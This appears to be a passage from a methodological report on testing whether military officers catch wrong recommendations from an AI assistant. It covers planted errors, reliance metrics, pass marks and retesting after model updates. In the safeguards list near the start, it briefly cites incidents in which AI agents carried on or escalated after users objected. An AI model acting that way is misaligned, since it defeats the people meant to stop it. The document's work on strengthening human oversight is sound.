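Military use would be far more dangerous than use at airports. A screener who misses a fictional gun lets through a harmless bag, but an officer who misses a planted error approves a real movement on a bad road. An organisation that wanted to plant errors in live work would need at least these safeguards:

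- Every planted item carries a hidden tag, and the software that transmits orders blocks anything with that tag. It also blocks any order whose tag it can't read.
- The block is separate from the assistant. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined incidents in which people failed to stop an AI agent. In 25 of 42 incidents with less autonomous agents, the agent carried on or escalated after the user had objected.
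- The officer learns that the item was planted immediately after deciding, and sees the genuine recommendation while there is still time to judge it.
- The item appears on one screen only. If it reached a shared map or another unit's message queue, someone else could act on it. Testers also delete it from any records that the assistant uses later.
- A controller outside the officer's team knows about every planted item, can withdraw it at any moment, and allows none when a decision is urgent.

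Testers should rehearse the whole chain with the transmitter disconnected before they plant any errors. They should never plant errors in a system that acts without waiting for approval, because the officer would have no chance to stop it from acting on them.

These safeguards don't remove the risk that officers will dismiss a genuine warning as another test. For recommendations to strike a target, that risk and the harm a failed block could cause are too great. It is safer to have officers judge saved cases on a separate machine during an ordinary shift. They would be as tired and busy as usual, and no order could leave the machine. But they would know the cases were not real, so they would probably catch more errors than in their actual work.

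## Scoring whether operators follow right advice and reject wrong advice

When an officer approves a planted error, the evaluator can't tell from the approval alone whether the assistant caused the mistake. The assistant may have misled an officer who was about to choose the safer road, or merely failed to help one who already preferred the dangerous road. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs to know what the officer would have decided without the assistant.

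### Two decisions for each case

The usual solution is to collect two decisions. The officer studies the reports and chooses a road, then sees the recommendation and its rationale and keeps or changes the choice. The evaluator scores both choices against ground truth. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step protocol. Four showed people the advice from the start, and some of those four used both methods.

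In the invented example, twenty officers judge 160 right recommendations and 40 wrong ones, each a choice between two roads. Before seeing the advice, they choose the better road in 120 of the 160 cases where the advice is right and in 24 of the 40 where it is wrong. After seeing it, they choose the better road in 150 and 12 of those cases. No officer abandons a choice that the recommendation agrees with, so only six combinations of right or wrong advice, first choice and final choice occur.

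| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Judgments | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 120 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
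| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The last three columns list researchers' terms under three competing views of good reliance. Ten of the reviewed experiments used the traditional view, in which over-reliance and under-reliance depend only on the recommendation and the person's final choice, not on what the person thought beforehand.

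Another ten took the appropriateness view, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). It covers only cases where the person and the system initially disagree and one of them is right, because agreement may be a coincidence. For example, an officer who already preferred the southern road and then accepts a recommendation to take it has not shown any ability to tell good advice from bad.

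The remaining two experiments took the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on decisions is beneficial or harmful. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that this view uses odds ratios instead of proportions to measure the influence. The view's terms can confuse readers because "beneficial over-reliance" refers to something desirable, when a person drops a wrong choice after receiving right advice.

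### Six measures and what they leave out

The table gives the common measures, calculated from the same 200 judgments.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final choices that match the recommendation ÷ all final choices | 178 ÷ 200 = 89% |
| Switch fraction | Choices changed to match the recommendation ÷ first choices that differed from it | 42 ÷ 64 = 66% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% |
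| Under-reliance | Right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations | 10 ÷ 160 = 6% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first choices corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first choices that met right advice | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first choices kept despite wrong advice ÷ right first choices that met wrong advice | 12 ÷ 24 = 50% |

The 89 per cent agreement overstates how much the officers depended on the assistant, because 136 of the 178 final choices that agreed with it had matched its recommendation before the officers saw it. The switch fraction counts only the 42 choices that the recommendation changed, but it combines 30 corrections with 12 new mistakes. Raees and Papangelis therefore class both fractions as measures of reliance, not of appropriate reliance. Eight of the experiments reported the agreement fraction, and eight reported the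 switch fraction.

The officer had already chosen the bad road in 16 of the 28 cases counted as over-reliance. Only the other 12 bear on whether the assistant leads officers astray, but all 28 bear on whether officers will stop a bad convoy, because the safeguard failed in every one.

Under-reliance looks negligible at 6 per cent because the officers already agreed with most of the right recommendations. Only 40 cases had a right recommendation that could correct an officer's mistake, and the officers rejected it in ten of them, or 25 per cent.

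RAIR and RSR avoid these problems by leaving out the 136 judgments where officer and assistant agreed from the start, but this leaves few cases to score. With 12 successes in 24 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for RSR runs from 31 to 69 per cent, even if the judgments are independent. RSR can also be high for officers who know little about roads. If a group initially chose the better road in only 4 of the 40 cases with wrong advice and kept 3 of those choices, its RSR would be 75 per cent although it had approved 37 bad convoys.

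Neither measure is much use alone, because officers who accept all advice have a RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of zero, and officers who never change their minds have the reverse. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines both measures by marking each case 1 or 0 and dividing one total by another, so they are easy to calculate in a spreadsheet.

The same name can refer to different calculations, so a reader needs to check which counts a study used. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for switching from a right first choice to wrong advice. The officers did this in 12 of the 24 cases where they could have, or 50 per cent. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 12 by all 64 initial disagreements, giving 19 per cent. The same group of officers can therefore have an over-reliance of 70, 50 or 19 per cent,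 depending on the calculation.

### Final accuracy

The officers' final choices were right in 162 of 200 cases, or 81 per cent, up from 72 per cent before they saw the recommendations. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 80 per cent. The officers rejected 12 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, so they made two more correct decisions than if they had accepted them all. They therefore narrowly achieved complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

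Even that gain depends on how many errors the test contains. Suppose one recommendation in 50 is wrong in service and the officers accept and reject at the same rates as in the test. They would be right about 92 per cent of the time, while accepting every recommendation would be right 98 per cent of the time. At these rates, the officers do better than accepting everything only if more than about one recommendation in six is wrong. But accuracy counts a needless detour and an ambush as equal errors, so a commander could reasonably keep the officers even if they lower accuracy.

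### Confidence

Calibration is how closely operators' confidence in recommendations matches how often those recommendations are right. To measure it, the evaluator asks operators after each final choice to estimate the percentage chance that the recommendation was right. The officers accepted 178 recommendations, of which 150 (84 per cent) were right. If their average confidence in those recommendations was 95 per cent, they were overconfident by 11 percentage points.

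An average can look good for a poor reason. An officer who says 84 per cent every time matches the true rate but has no idea which recommendations are bad. The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, takes both things into account:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. The table compares three ways officers might have answered for the 178 accepted recommendations.

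| Stated confidence | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 95% | 0.144 |
| 84% every time | 84% | 0.133 |
| 95% for 120 recommendations (114 right), 62% for 58 (36 right) | 84% | 0.109 |

Removing the overconfidence improves the score by only 0.011. Knowing which recommendations are doubtful improves it by another 0.024 and is more useful to a commander, who can ask for a second look at the 58. An evaluator should also collect percentages for the 22 rejected recommendations, since officers may be just as wrong about those.

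### Accepting too many, or accepting the wrong ones

Two operators can accept the same number of recommendations and get very different results if one accepts mostly good ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses how often people follow advice with how well they judge when to follow it. This definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. When a team of people and AI does worse than the AI alone, researchers infer that people relied on the AI too little. But most of the lost accuracy may have come from people accepting the AI's errors, which the same definition counts as relying on it too much.

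The usual definition also counts every mistake equally, even though accepting a bad recommendation is a smaller failure when the two roads looked about the same than when the other road was plainly better.

Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first choice and the recommendation, and who knows how likely each choice is to be right. Four scores are needed. Here they are for the convoy officers, counting every correct decision equally:

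- **The baseline** is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping the first choice (144 right) or always accepting the recommendation (160 right). It is 160.
- **The benchmark** is the ideal decision-maker's score. In 184 cases the officer's first choice or the recommendation was right, so choosing perfectly between them gives 184.
- **The benchmark at the officers' own reliance level** is the best score for someone who, like them, accepts the recommendation in 42 of the 64 disagreements. The recommendation is right in only 40 of those, so this person must accept two bad ones and scores 182.
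- **The actual score** is 162.

Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts and express each as a share of the possible gain, which is the benchmark minus the baseline:

reliance loss = (184 − 182) ÷ (184 − 160) = 8%

discrimination loss = (182 − 162) ÷ (184 − 160) = 83%

The officers achieved the remaining 8 per cent. They accepted 42 recommendations that they had disagreed with, close to the ideal 40, but 12 of the 42 were wrong. Telling them to trust the assistant less would achieve little, because they need to learn which recommendations to doubt.

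The benchmark of 184 is an upper limit, because it assumes that someone with the same information could always work out the right choice. Guo and colleagues describe a lower limit, which they calculate by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. The upper limit is fair for planted errors that experienced officers have found when given enough time, but it would be unfair for a case that depended on an ambush nobody could have foreseen. The framework also works with payoffs instead of counts, so an evaluator can penalize an ambush more than a detour.

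Applying the method to published experiments changed the conclusions drawn from some of them. Lai and Tan had people detect fake hotel reviews with AI help. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding their judgment to the AI's, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

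Bansal and others used law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. They suspected that explanations had not helped because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did accept too much advice, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

### West Point cadets and civilians

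Military evidence on reliance is scarce. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran a two-step experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, they gave an answer and then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right. Participants saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it.

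The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). The rates of failing to follow right advice, which the paper calls algorithm aversion, were practically the same, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians.

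The paper also gives error rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These are about twice as high, mostly because they come from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, about half the total. The 516 and 1,592 rounds used for the lower rates appear to include rounds with right advice, where this error is impossible. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions had AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, which is close to 516. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI, and knowledge and experience of it. Its 95 per cent intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

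The higher rates are more relevant to an armed force that wants to know how often wrong advice will mislead its people. Even these rates are not comparable with the convoy officers' over-reliance of 70 per cent, because they leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. The comparable figure for the officers is 12 of 40, or 30 per cent.

The aversion rate is harder to accept. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had right advice, 229 cases of aversion would mean that they rejected it 89 per cent of the time. They would have had to start with the wrong answer in nearly all of those rounds, although they had been right in 77 per cent of practice rounds. The count almost certainly includes rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it. The same method would give the convoy officers 130 cases of aversion in 200 judgments, or 65 per cent, even though they rejected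 only ten right recommendations.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They still conclude that people were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice, but the counts don't support that. The counts also don't show that the two groups were equally averse. To compare the groups, an evaluator would need each group's RAIR, which counts only people whose first answer was wrong.

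Cadets and civilians had similar trust scores, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the statistical model, trust did not predict who made these errors. This may be partly because the questionnaire's seven statements were about AI in general, such as whether it is exciting or sinister.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used a questionnaire about the AI system participants were using and found a moderate correlation (0.43) between self-rated reliance and following the system's advice. A more specific questionnaire can therefore partly predict how much people will follow a system's advice, but not whether they are right to follow it.

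### What the three-year gap allows

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they can't prove it. Timing could also explain the difference. The civilians took part in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cadets three years later, when many students had seen a chatbot make confident mistakes. The researchers reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on technology and that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably changed little. But they also attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to those three years.

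No statistical adjustment can settle this, because every cadet took part in 2025 and every civilian in 2022. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were American, 72 per cent of them were men, and they volunteered in return for a few course points. They were also much better at the task. The civilians were right in only 52 per cent of practice rounds, about the same as guessing. A fair test of West Point's training would compare cadets before and after it, or compare them with other American students tested in the same month.

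One result suggests that cadets took account of evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. That habit would be sensible in military service, but it could not help the cadets in this experiment because whether the advice was right did not depend on the description.

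### Trials with language models

The aircraft advice was a single word, whereas a language model's advice also includes an argument for its answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer two difficult logic questions from the law-school admission test, read advice from GPT-4o and answer again. The advice was right about half the time. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer that the information should be verified, with highlights on words the model had generated with low confidence, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the argument.

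The table gives the results for people whose first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Kept own answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both made people significantly more likely to resist wrong advice, but they also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice, as one would expect if people had become more cautious in general. Only the disclaimer improved both figures. Bo and colleagues measured the overall effect by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. With the disclaimer, this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a narrowly statistically significant increase.

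A one-line disclaimer contains no information about which answers are wrong, so it can't have taught anyone how the model behaves. At best it made people check more carefully. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day.

Bo and colleagues call the last column relative self-reliance, but their measure differs from Schemmer and colleagues'. Each question had five options, so a person and the model could give different wrong answers. If the person then kept their own wrong answer instead of switching to the model's, Bo and colleagues counted this as correct self-reliance. Participants' first answers were right only 36 per cent of the time, so this probably happened often.

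With the advice, accuracy rose to 46 per cent. If people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, accuracy would have been 62 per cent. Across all four groups, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from the results, which is a good reason to ask for percentages.

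The same people also estimated the number of beans in a jar, a task closer to asking an assistant how much fuel a convoy needs. For numerical advice, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an officer estimates 4,000 litres, sees the assistant's estimate of 6,000 and settles on 5,000, the weight is 0.5. The evaluator must decide how far someone has to move to count as relying on the advice. With plain advice, the rate of resisting bad estimates was 15 per cent when any movement counted, 39 per cent when people had to move more than halfway, and 68 per cent when they had to adopt the model's number almost exactly. An evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing the results. No version of the advice, including the one with the disclaimer, significantly improved the overall ratio on this task.

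*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) has since tested explanations in ordinary language and found a similar weakness. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If most advice is right, an overall score can rise simply because people accept more advice.

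A language model's advice can also be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, a movement plan might name the right road but the wrong departure time. As in a prediction test, the evaluator can score each decision separately, so that an officer who keeps the road and changes the departure time gets credit for both decisions.

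### Whether deciding first changes the behaviour

The convoy officer normally looks at the assistant's recommendation before choosing a road. A test that makes the officer choose first may prevent some of the over-reliance the evaluator wants to measure.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment by Buçinca and others on ways to make people think harder about AI advice, such as having them decide first and then update the decision. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Bo and colleagues accept that their own protocol may also have reduced over-reliance. They chose it because online workers have little stake in the questions, and they thought showing the advice immediately would make over-reliance artificially high. A tired officer managing three other convoys may behave more like an uninterested online worker than they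 assume.

Deciding first could also make people stubborn, since changing an answer means admitting a mistake. The reminder of their first answer may have had this effect on the cadets and civilians, although both groups saw it.

The most direct evidence is mixed. Fogliato and others asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's assessment with the question, and others saw it only after making their own prediction. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and think this conclusion should be reconsidered, because the best attainable scores differed between the groups.

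An evaluator can check whether deciding first changes how officers respond to the recommendation by dividing them into two groups. One group decides before seeing the recommendation, and the other sees it immediately, as officers do in service. The evaluator can compare agreement, over-reliance, under-reliance and final accuracy across the groups, because these measures need only the final choice. If over-reliance is 70 per cent among officers who decide first and 85 per cent among the others, 85 per cent is the better estimate of over-reliance in service. The difference may also be a reason to change the procedure so that officers always decide first.

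RAIR and RSR require an initial choice from each person, so the evaluator can't calculate them for the group that sees the recommendation immediately. The officers who work without AI provide a partial substitute. If 40 per cent of them choose the bad road in the cases where the assistant is wrong, and 85 per cent of the officers who see its recommendation choose that road, the advice accounts for about 45 of those 85 percentage points. This group average doesn't identify which officers the advice misled.

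### Good reliance without understanding

Officers who know the roads well can get good reliance scores without knowing how the assistant works, as they can on an unbalanced prediction test. Participants in the aircraft task could also do well by comparing the picture with the guide, without knowing anything about the AI. The cadets' lower error rate is therefore evidence that wrong advice misled them less often, but not that they understood the system better.

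Reliance also depends on what people believe about their own ability. In a study of 249 people, He and colleagues found that those who overestimated their performance on logic questions relied too little on the AI. The researchers gave some participants a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. The tutorial made their self-assessments more accurate, and those who had overrated themselves tended to rely on the AI more appropriately, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse afterwards, possibly because they now thought they were better than the AI. An evaluator who saw only the reliance scores might have concluded that participants' understanding of the system had improved or worsened.

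Knowing the assistant's track record can be enough too. An officer who knows only that the assistant is right in 80 per cent of cases, and that their own choices are right in 72 per cent, has good reason to accept every recommendation. That officer would score 80 per cent, one point below the officers who tried to check, and would have an over-reliance of 100 per cent.

A more detailed record is harder to distinguish from understanding. Suppose an officer has noticed that the assistant does badly on roads that have just reopened, but doesn't know that it ignores traffic. The officer will reject the northern road and could have a high RAIR and a high RSR. But rejecting reopened roads will fail when a reopened road really is safer, or when the assistant recommends a road that never closed but that drivers avoided for a fortnight because of a fuel shortage. An officer who knows that the assistant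 ignores traffic can get both right, so an evaluator can include a few cases of each kind and score them separately.

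## Reading the scores together and deciding whether operators pass

An evaluator who has run all these tests has five sets of scores for the same officers: probes, predictions, planted errors, reliance and a trust survey. The scores often disagree, so the easiest test to run can't replace the others. The disagreements can also help show what is wrong.

### How far the measures agree

Most of the evidence concerns the relationship between awareness and performance. Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) collected 678 correlations between the two from 77 papers. The average was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both scores follow a bell curve, an officer with above-average awareness has about a 58 per cent chance of above-average performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. A single result could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60.

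Endsley's rival synthesis, which left out results that were not statistically significant or nearly so, reported average correlations of 0.41 to 0.53, depending on the measure. When Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 results from 38 of her papers, the average fell to 0.29. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, which pooled 265 results, calls the relationship moderate, while Bakdash's team calls theirs weak. Researchers conventionally call a correlation of 0.3 medium, so part of this disagreement may be about which word to use.

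These averages may understate the real relationship, because unreliable tests weaken any correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If the reliability of the probes is 0.5 and that of the performance score is 0.6, a true correlation of 0.47 will appear as 0.26. A correlation also measures only a straight-line relationship. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found a curved relationship in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*.

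*Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems*, a meta-analysis of 26 eye-tracking studies, found an average correlation between gaze and performance of about 0.48 in simulations that closely reproduced the mental work of the job, and about 0.18 in less faithful ones. An evaluator whose measures disagree should therefore check whether the test resembled the job before drawing conclusions about the officers.

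Different measures can also give conflicting results on whether a new display helps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency, which means showing operators what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. About half had a military setting. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness; some found that transparency improved it and others found no effect. One used both SAGAT and SART, and only the SAGAT scores improved.

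The results were better where people had to accept or reject a system's proposals, as the convoy officer does. In two similar experiments, people with more transparent displays accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. But when licensed nuclear operators supervised automation starting up a whole plant, extra displays of its activities made no difference to their awareness or their ratings of their own performance. With the extra displays, they noticed fewer deviations in the process and did less checking, which an evaluator using only the probes or the ratings would have missed.

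Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176, so the review doesn't show how often trained officers would show either pattern. It still gives a good reason not to add the scores into a single "understanding index", because officers who do well on the probes but miss the errors would get the same total as officers who do the reverse.

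### What the patterns mean

Each pattern in the table has at least two plausible causes that need different remedies. The third column gives a follow-up test and the result that would support each cause.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Follow-up test and result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good probe scores, poor error detection | Officers know the facts but have no time to apply them | Plant new errors with no time limit. Officers catch many more | Procedure: fewer convoys per officer |
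| | The probes covered the roads and not the assistant | Ask probes about the assistant. Scores are low | Training on how the assistant fails |
| Good reliance, poor prediction | Officers know these roads well enough to manage without knowing the assistant | Use roads they have never seen. Reliance gets worse | Training, or a procedure that limits the assistant to familiar areas |
| | The assistant is too erratic to predict | Run each case 20 times. Recommendations vary | System: make the output more consistent |
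| Good prediction, over-reliance | Officers think the assistant's method is sound | Ask them to defend its choice. They cite the attack count | Training on why the method fails |
| | Officers see the error but objecting costs too much | Collect private judgments that nobody will act on. They name the error | Procedure: make objecting as quick as approving |
| High trust, low scores on everything else | Any fluent text reassures them | Compare real rationales, placeholders and no text. Trust is equally high with both kinds of text and lower without | Interface: show the reports and counts the assistant used |
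| | They have seen only good recommendations | Show new officers a set of real failures first. Their trust is lower and they catch more errors | Training that includes failures |

Missed errors can have two causes at once. If officers catch 30 per cent of errors under time pressure and 55 per cent without it, time pressure explains some of the misses, but the rest need another explanation. Follow-up tests need new cases, because officers who have discussed the first set will know what to look for.

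The table leaves out the most direct remedy for the convoy assistant, which is to make it compare attacks per convoy. Developers should fix a known flaw before anyone trains hundreds of officers to compensate for it. The officers then need testing on the flaws that remain.

### Setting the pass mark

The organisation should write down its pass mark before it sees any results, because people who have already seen a score of 81 per cent can easily find reasons to set the mark at 80.

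One way to set the pass mark is to consider the consequences of each kind of mistake. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 20 of them are wrong. The commander will tolerate the officers accepting at most two of the wrong ones, so they must catch 90 per cent. Each needless rejection takes staff time, and the staff can handle 49 a year, or 5 per cent of the 980 right recommendations. The commander has to choose these limits, because an evaluator has no authority to decide how many bad convoys are acceptable.

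The two limits must be applied together, because the officers in the invented example, with a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.0, could catch 90 per cent of wrong recommendations only by rejecting about 61 per cent of right ones. Meeting both limits takes a *d*′ of about 2.9. Officers also tend to catch fewer errors when errors are rare, so a score of 90 per cent on a test with many errors probably overstates the share they would catch when there are few.

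Another way is to compare officers who have the assistant with officers who don't, or with officers who use the older system. The table applies the invented officers' error rates, before and after they saw the advice, to a year of 1,000 recommendations:

| Worse road chosen | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant is right (980 cases) | 245 | 61 |
| When the assistant is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 14 |
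| Total | 253 | 75 |

These officers pass easily when compared with unaided work, but they fail badly against the commander's limit of two because they let 14 wrong recommendations through. Both verdicts are correct, since the assistant improves the choice of roads but the officers are a poor safeguard against its mistakes. A report that gives only the first verdict hasn't shown that human approval is an effective safeguard.

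When a new system is compared with an older one, a small test can miss a large difference, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the new system is no worse. The organisation should state in advance how much worse it would accept, say 5 percentage points, and pass the new system only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. It should also check that the older system was any good, because matching an untested system proves little.

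### An average that hides six failures

The pass mark can apply to each operator or to the unit as a whole. For example, a larger test might give each of twenty officers 20 wrong recommendations and set the mark at 80 per cent.

| Officers | Errors caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 officers | 19 of 20 each | 95% |
| 6 officers | 10 of 20 each | 50% |
| All 20 officers | 326 of 400 | 81.5% |

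The unit passes, but the six account for 60 of the 74 misses. If the officers share shifts equally, one of the six is on duty 30 per cent of the time, and half the bad recommendations on those shifts go through. Where one officer's approval is enough to send a convoy, each officer has to meet the pass mark. A unit mark makes sense if officers decide as a team, in which case the evaluator should test them as a team.

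Individual marks need a margin for luck. With 20 errors in the test, an officer who would catch 70 per cent in the long run still has about a 24 per cent chance of catching the 16 needed to pass. Borderline officers should therefore take a second set of cases. Scoring each error across all the officers also helps, because an 81.5 per cent average could include one kind of error that nobody caught.

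If few officers can reach the pass mark even after training, the assistant is unfit for the job with these officers and this workload. The organisation should change the assistant, the officers or the workload rather than lower the mark.

### If performance is good, does understanding matter?

Some people would drop the tests of understanding entirely. Commanders want convoys to arrive, and people use plenty of equipment well without knowing how it works. The weak link between awareness and performance supports this view. Bakdash and colleagues warn that measures that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. Prediction tests also take officers away from their work.

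The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, takes a similar approach in its January 2026 strategy (Department of War, 2026). Officials must judge the department's efforts to speed up AI adoption by system usage and mission impact, and base future funding mainly on those measures. Usage is a strange measure of success for a safeguard, because an officer who approves everything uses the assistant as much as anyone could.

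Overall accuracy has the same problem. When errors are as rare as one in 50, the officers in the example score lower than someone who approves everything. Accuracy alone would therefore favor officers who approve everything, and having no officer would give the same result for less money.

The score should reflect how much harm each kind of error does, as a defender of performance testing can point out. Suppose approving a wrong recommendation does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Over the year, the rubber stamp does 20*k* units of harm and the officers do 14*k* + 61, so the officers do less harm than the rubber stamp once *k* is above about 10. If the test also contains enough wrong recommendations, the evaluator can measure how well the safeguard works without asking anyone how the assistant reasons.

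This can't predict how operators will do on cases outside the test, where a rule of thumb such as rejecting reopened roads may fail. If an evaluator could test every way the assistant will fail, tests of understanding would add nothing to the verdict. Whether they are needed therefore depends on how closely the tested failures resemble future ones.

Performance alone is probably enough to decide whether operators pass when the system is narrow, never changes and has a long record of checked results. A language-model assistant is a poor candidate for this approach because it handles varied requests and its supplier replaces the model every few months. With such an assistant, officers should pass or fail on how they handle planted errors, and their results on probes and predictions should be used to judge whether that result is likely to last.

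### What makes a result out of date

A pass applies to particular people using a particular system for a particular job. Five changes can undo it.

**A new model version** can do this even if it is an improvement. Suppose an update makes the assistant account for traffic. The lieutenant, who learned to distrust its recommendations of unused roads, will now reject good ones. An update could cause the same problem with Kenny's self-driving car or any other system that people have learned to second-guess.

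If the assistant starts to receive a new kind of data, such as drone video, it may make mistakes that no officer has seen, even though the model is the same. The US operational test manual lists new sensors, data and data feeds among the changes that call for fresh evaluation.

Officers who passed a test on supply convoy routes haven't shown that they can judge routes for evacuating casualties, where an hour's delay may matter more than the risk of attack.

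Officers who rarely see an error get little practice at catching one, so the skill can fade. Nobody has established a standard interval for retesting it, so an organisation could retest a few officers after three months and a few others after six, and use the results to set its own interval.

If instructors know the planted errors, they will train officers to spot those errors. Some cases should stay hidden from instructors and developers until the day of the test.

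American policy makes model changes frequent. The Department of War wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that generative models change too often for a one-time test to remain valid. They also report that on 1 May the department went from one to eight approved suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks, without increasing its evaluation capacity to match. An officer may therefore have to learn how several models fail.

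Nobody can repeat a full test every month. A practical routine is to rerun the saved cases on each new version of the system, which needs no officers, and compare the recommendations and the effects of changed inputs with the old answer key. If nothing important has changed, a short test with a few officers is enough. If a blind spot has disappeared or a new one has appeared, earlier passes no longer count, and officers need to know about the change before their next shift.

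### What military test offices ask for

The clearest American requirement is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Testers must evaluate how far users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. These evaluations are close to the prediction and planted-error tests, but the manual doesn't specify a pass mark for either or the number of users to test.

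It also excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, so it doesn't cover an assistant built on a language model. A test team could still apply it to one.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises a framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office with 13 human topics and recommended actions for each. Testers should assess what users' mental models contain, how well those models help users predict the system, and what users know about its limits. They should measure situation awareness with more than self-reports, though the guidebook advises against promising this without the resources. To judge training, they should test representative users instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

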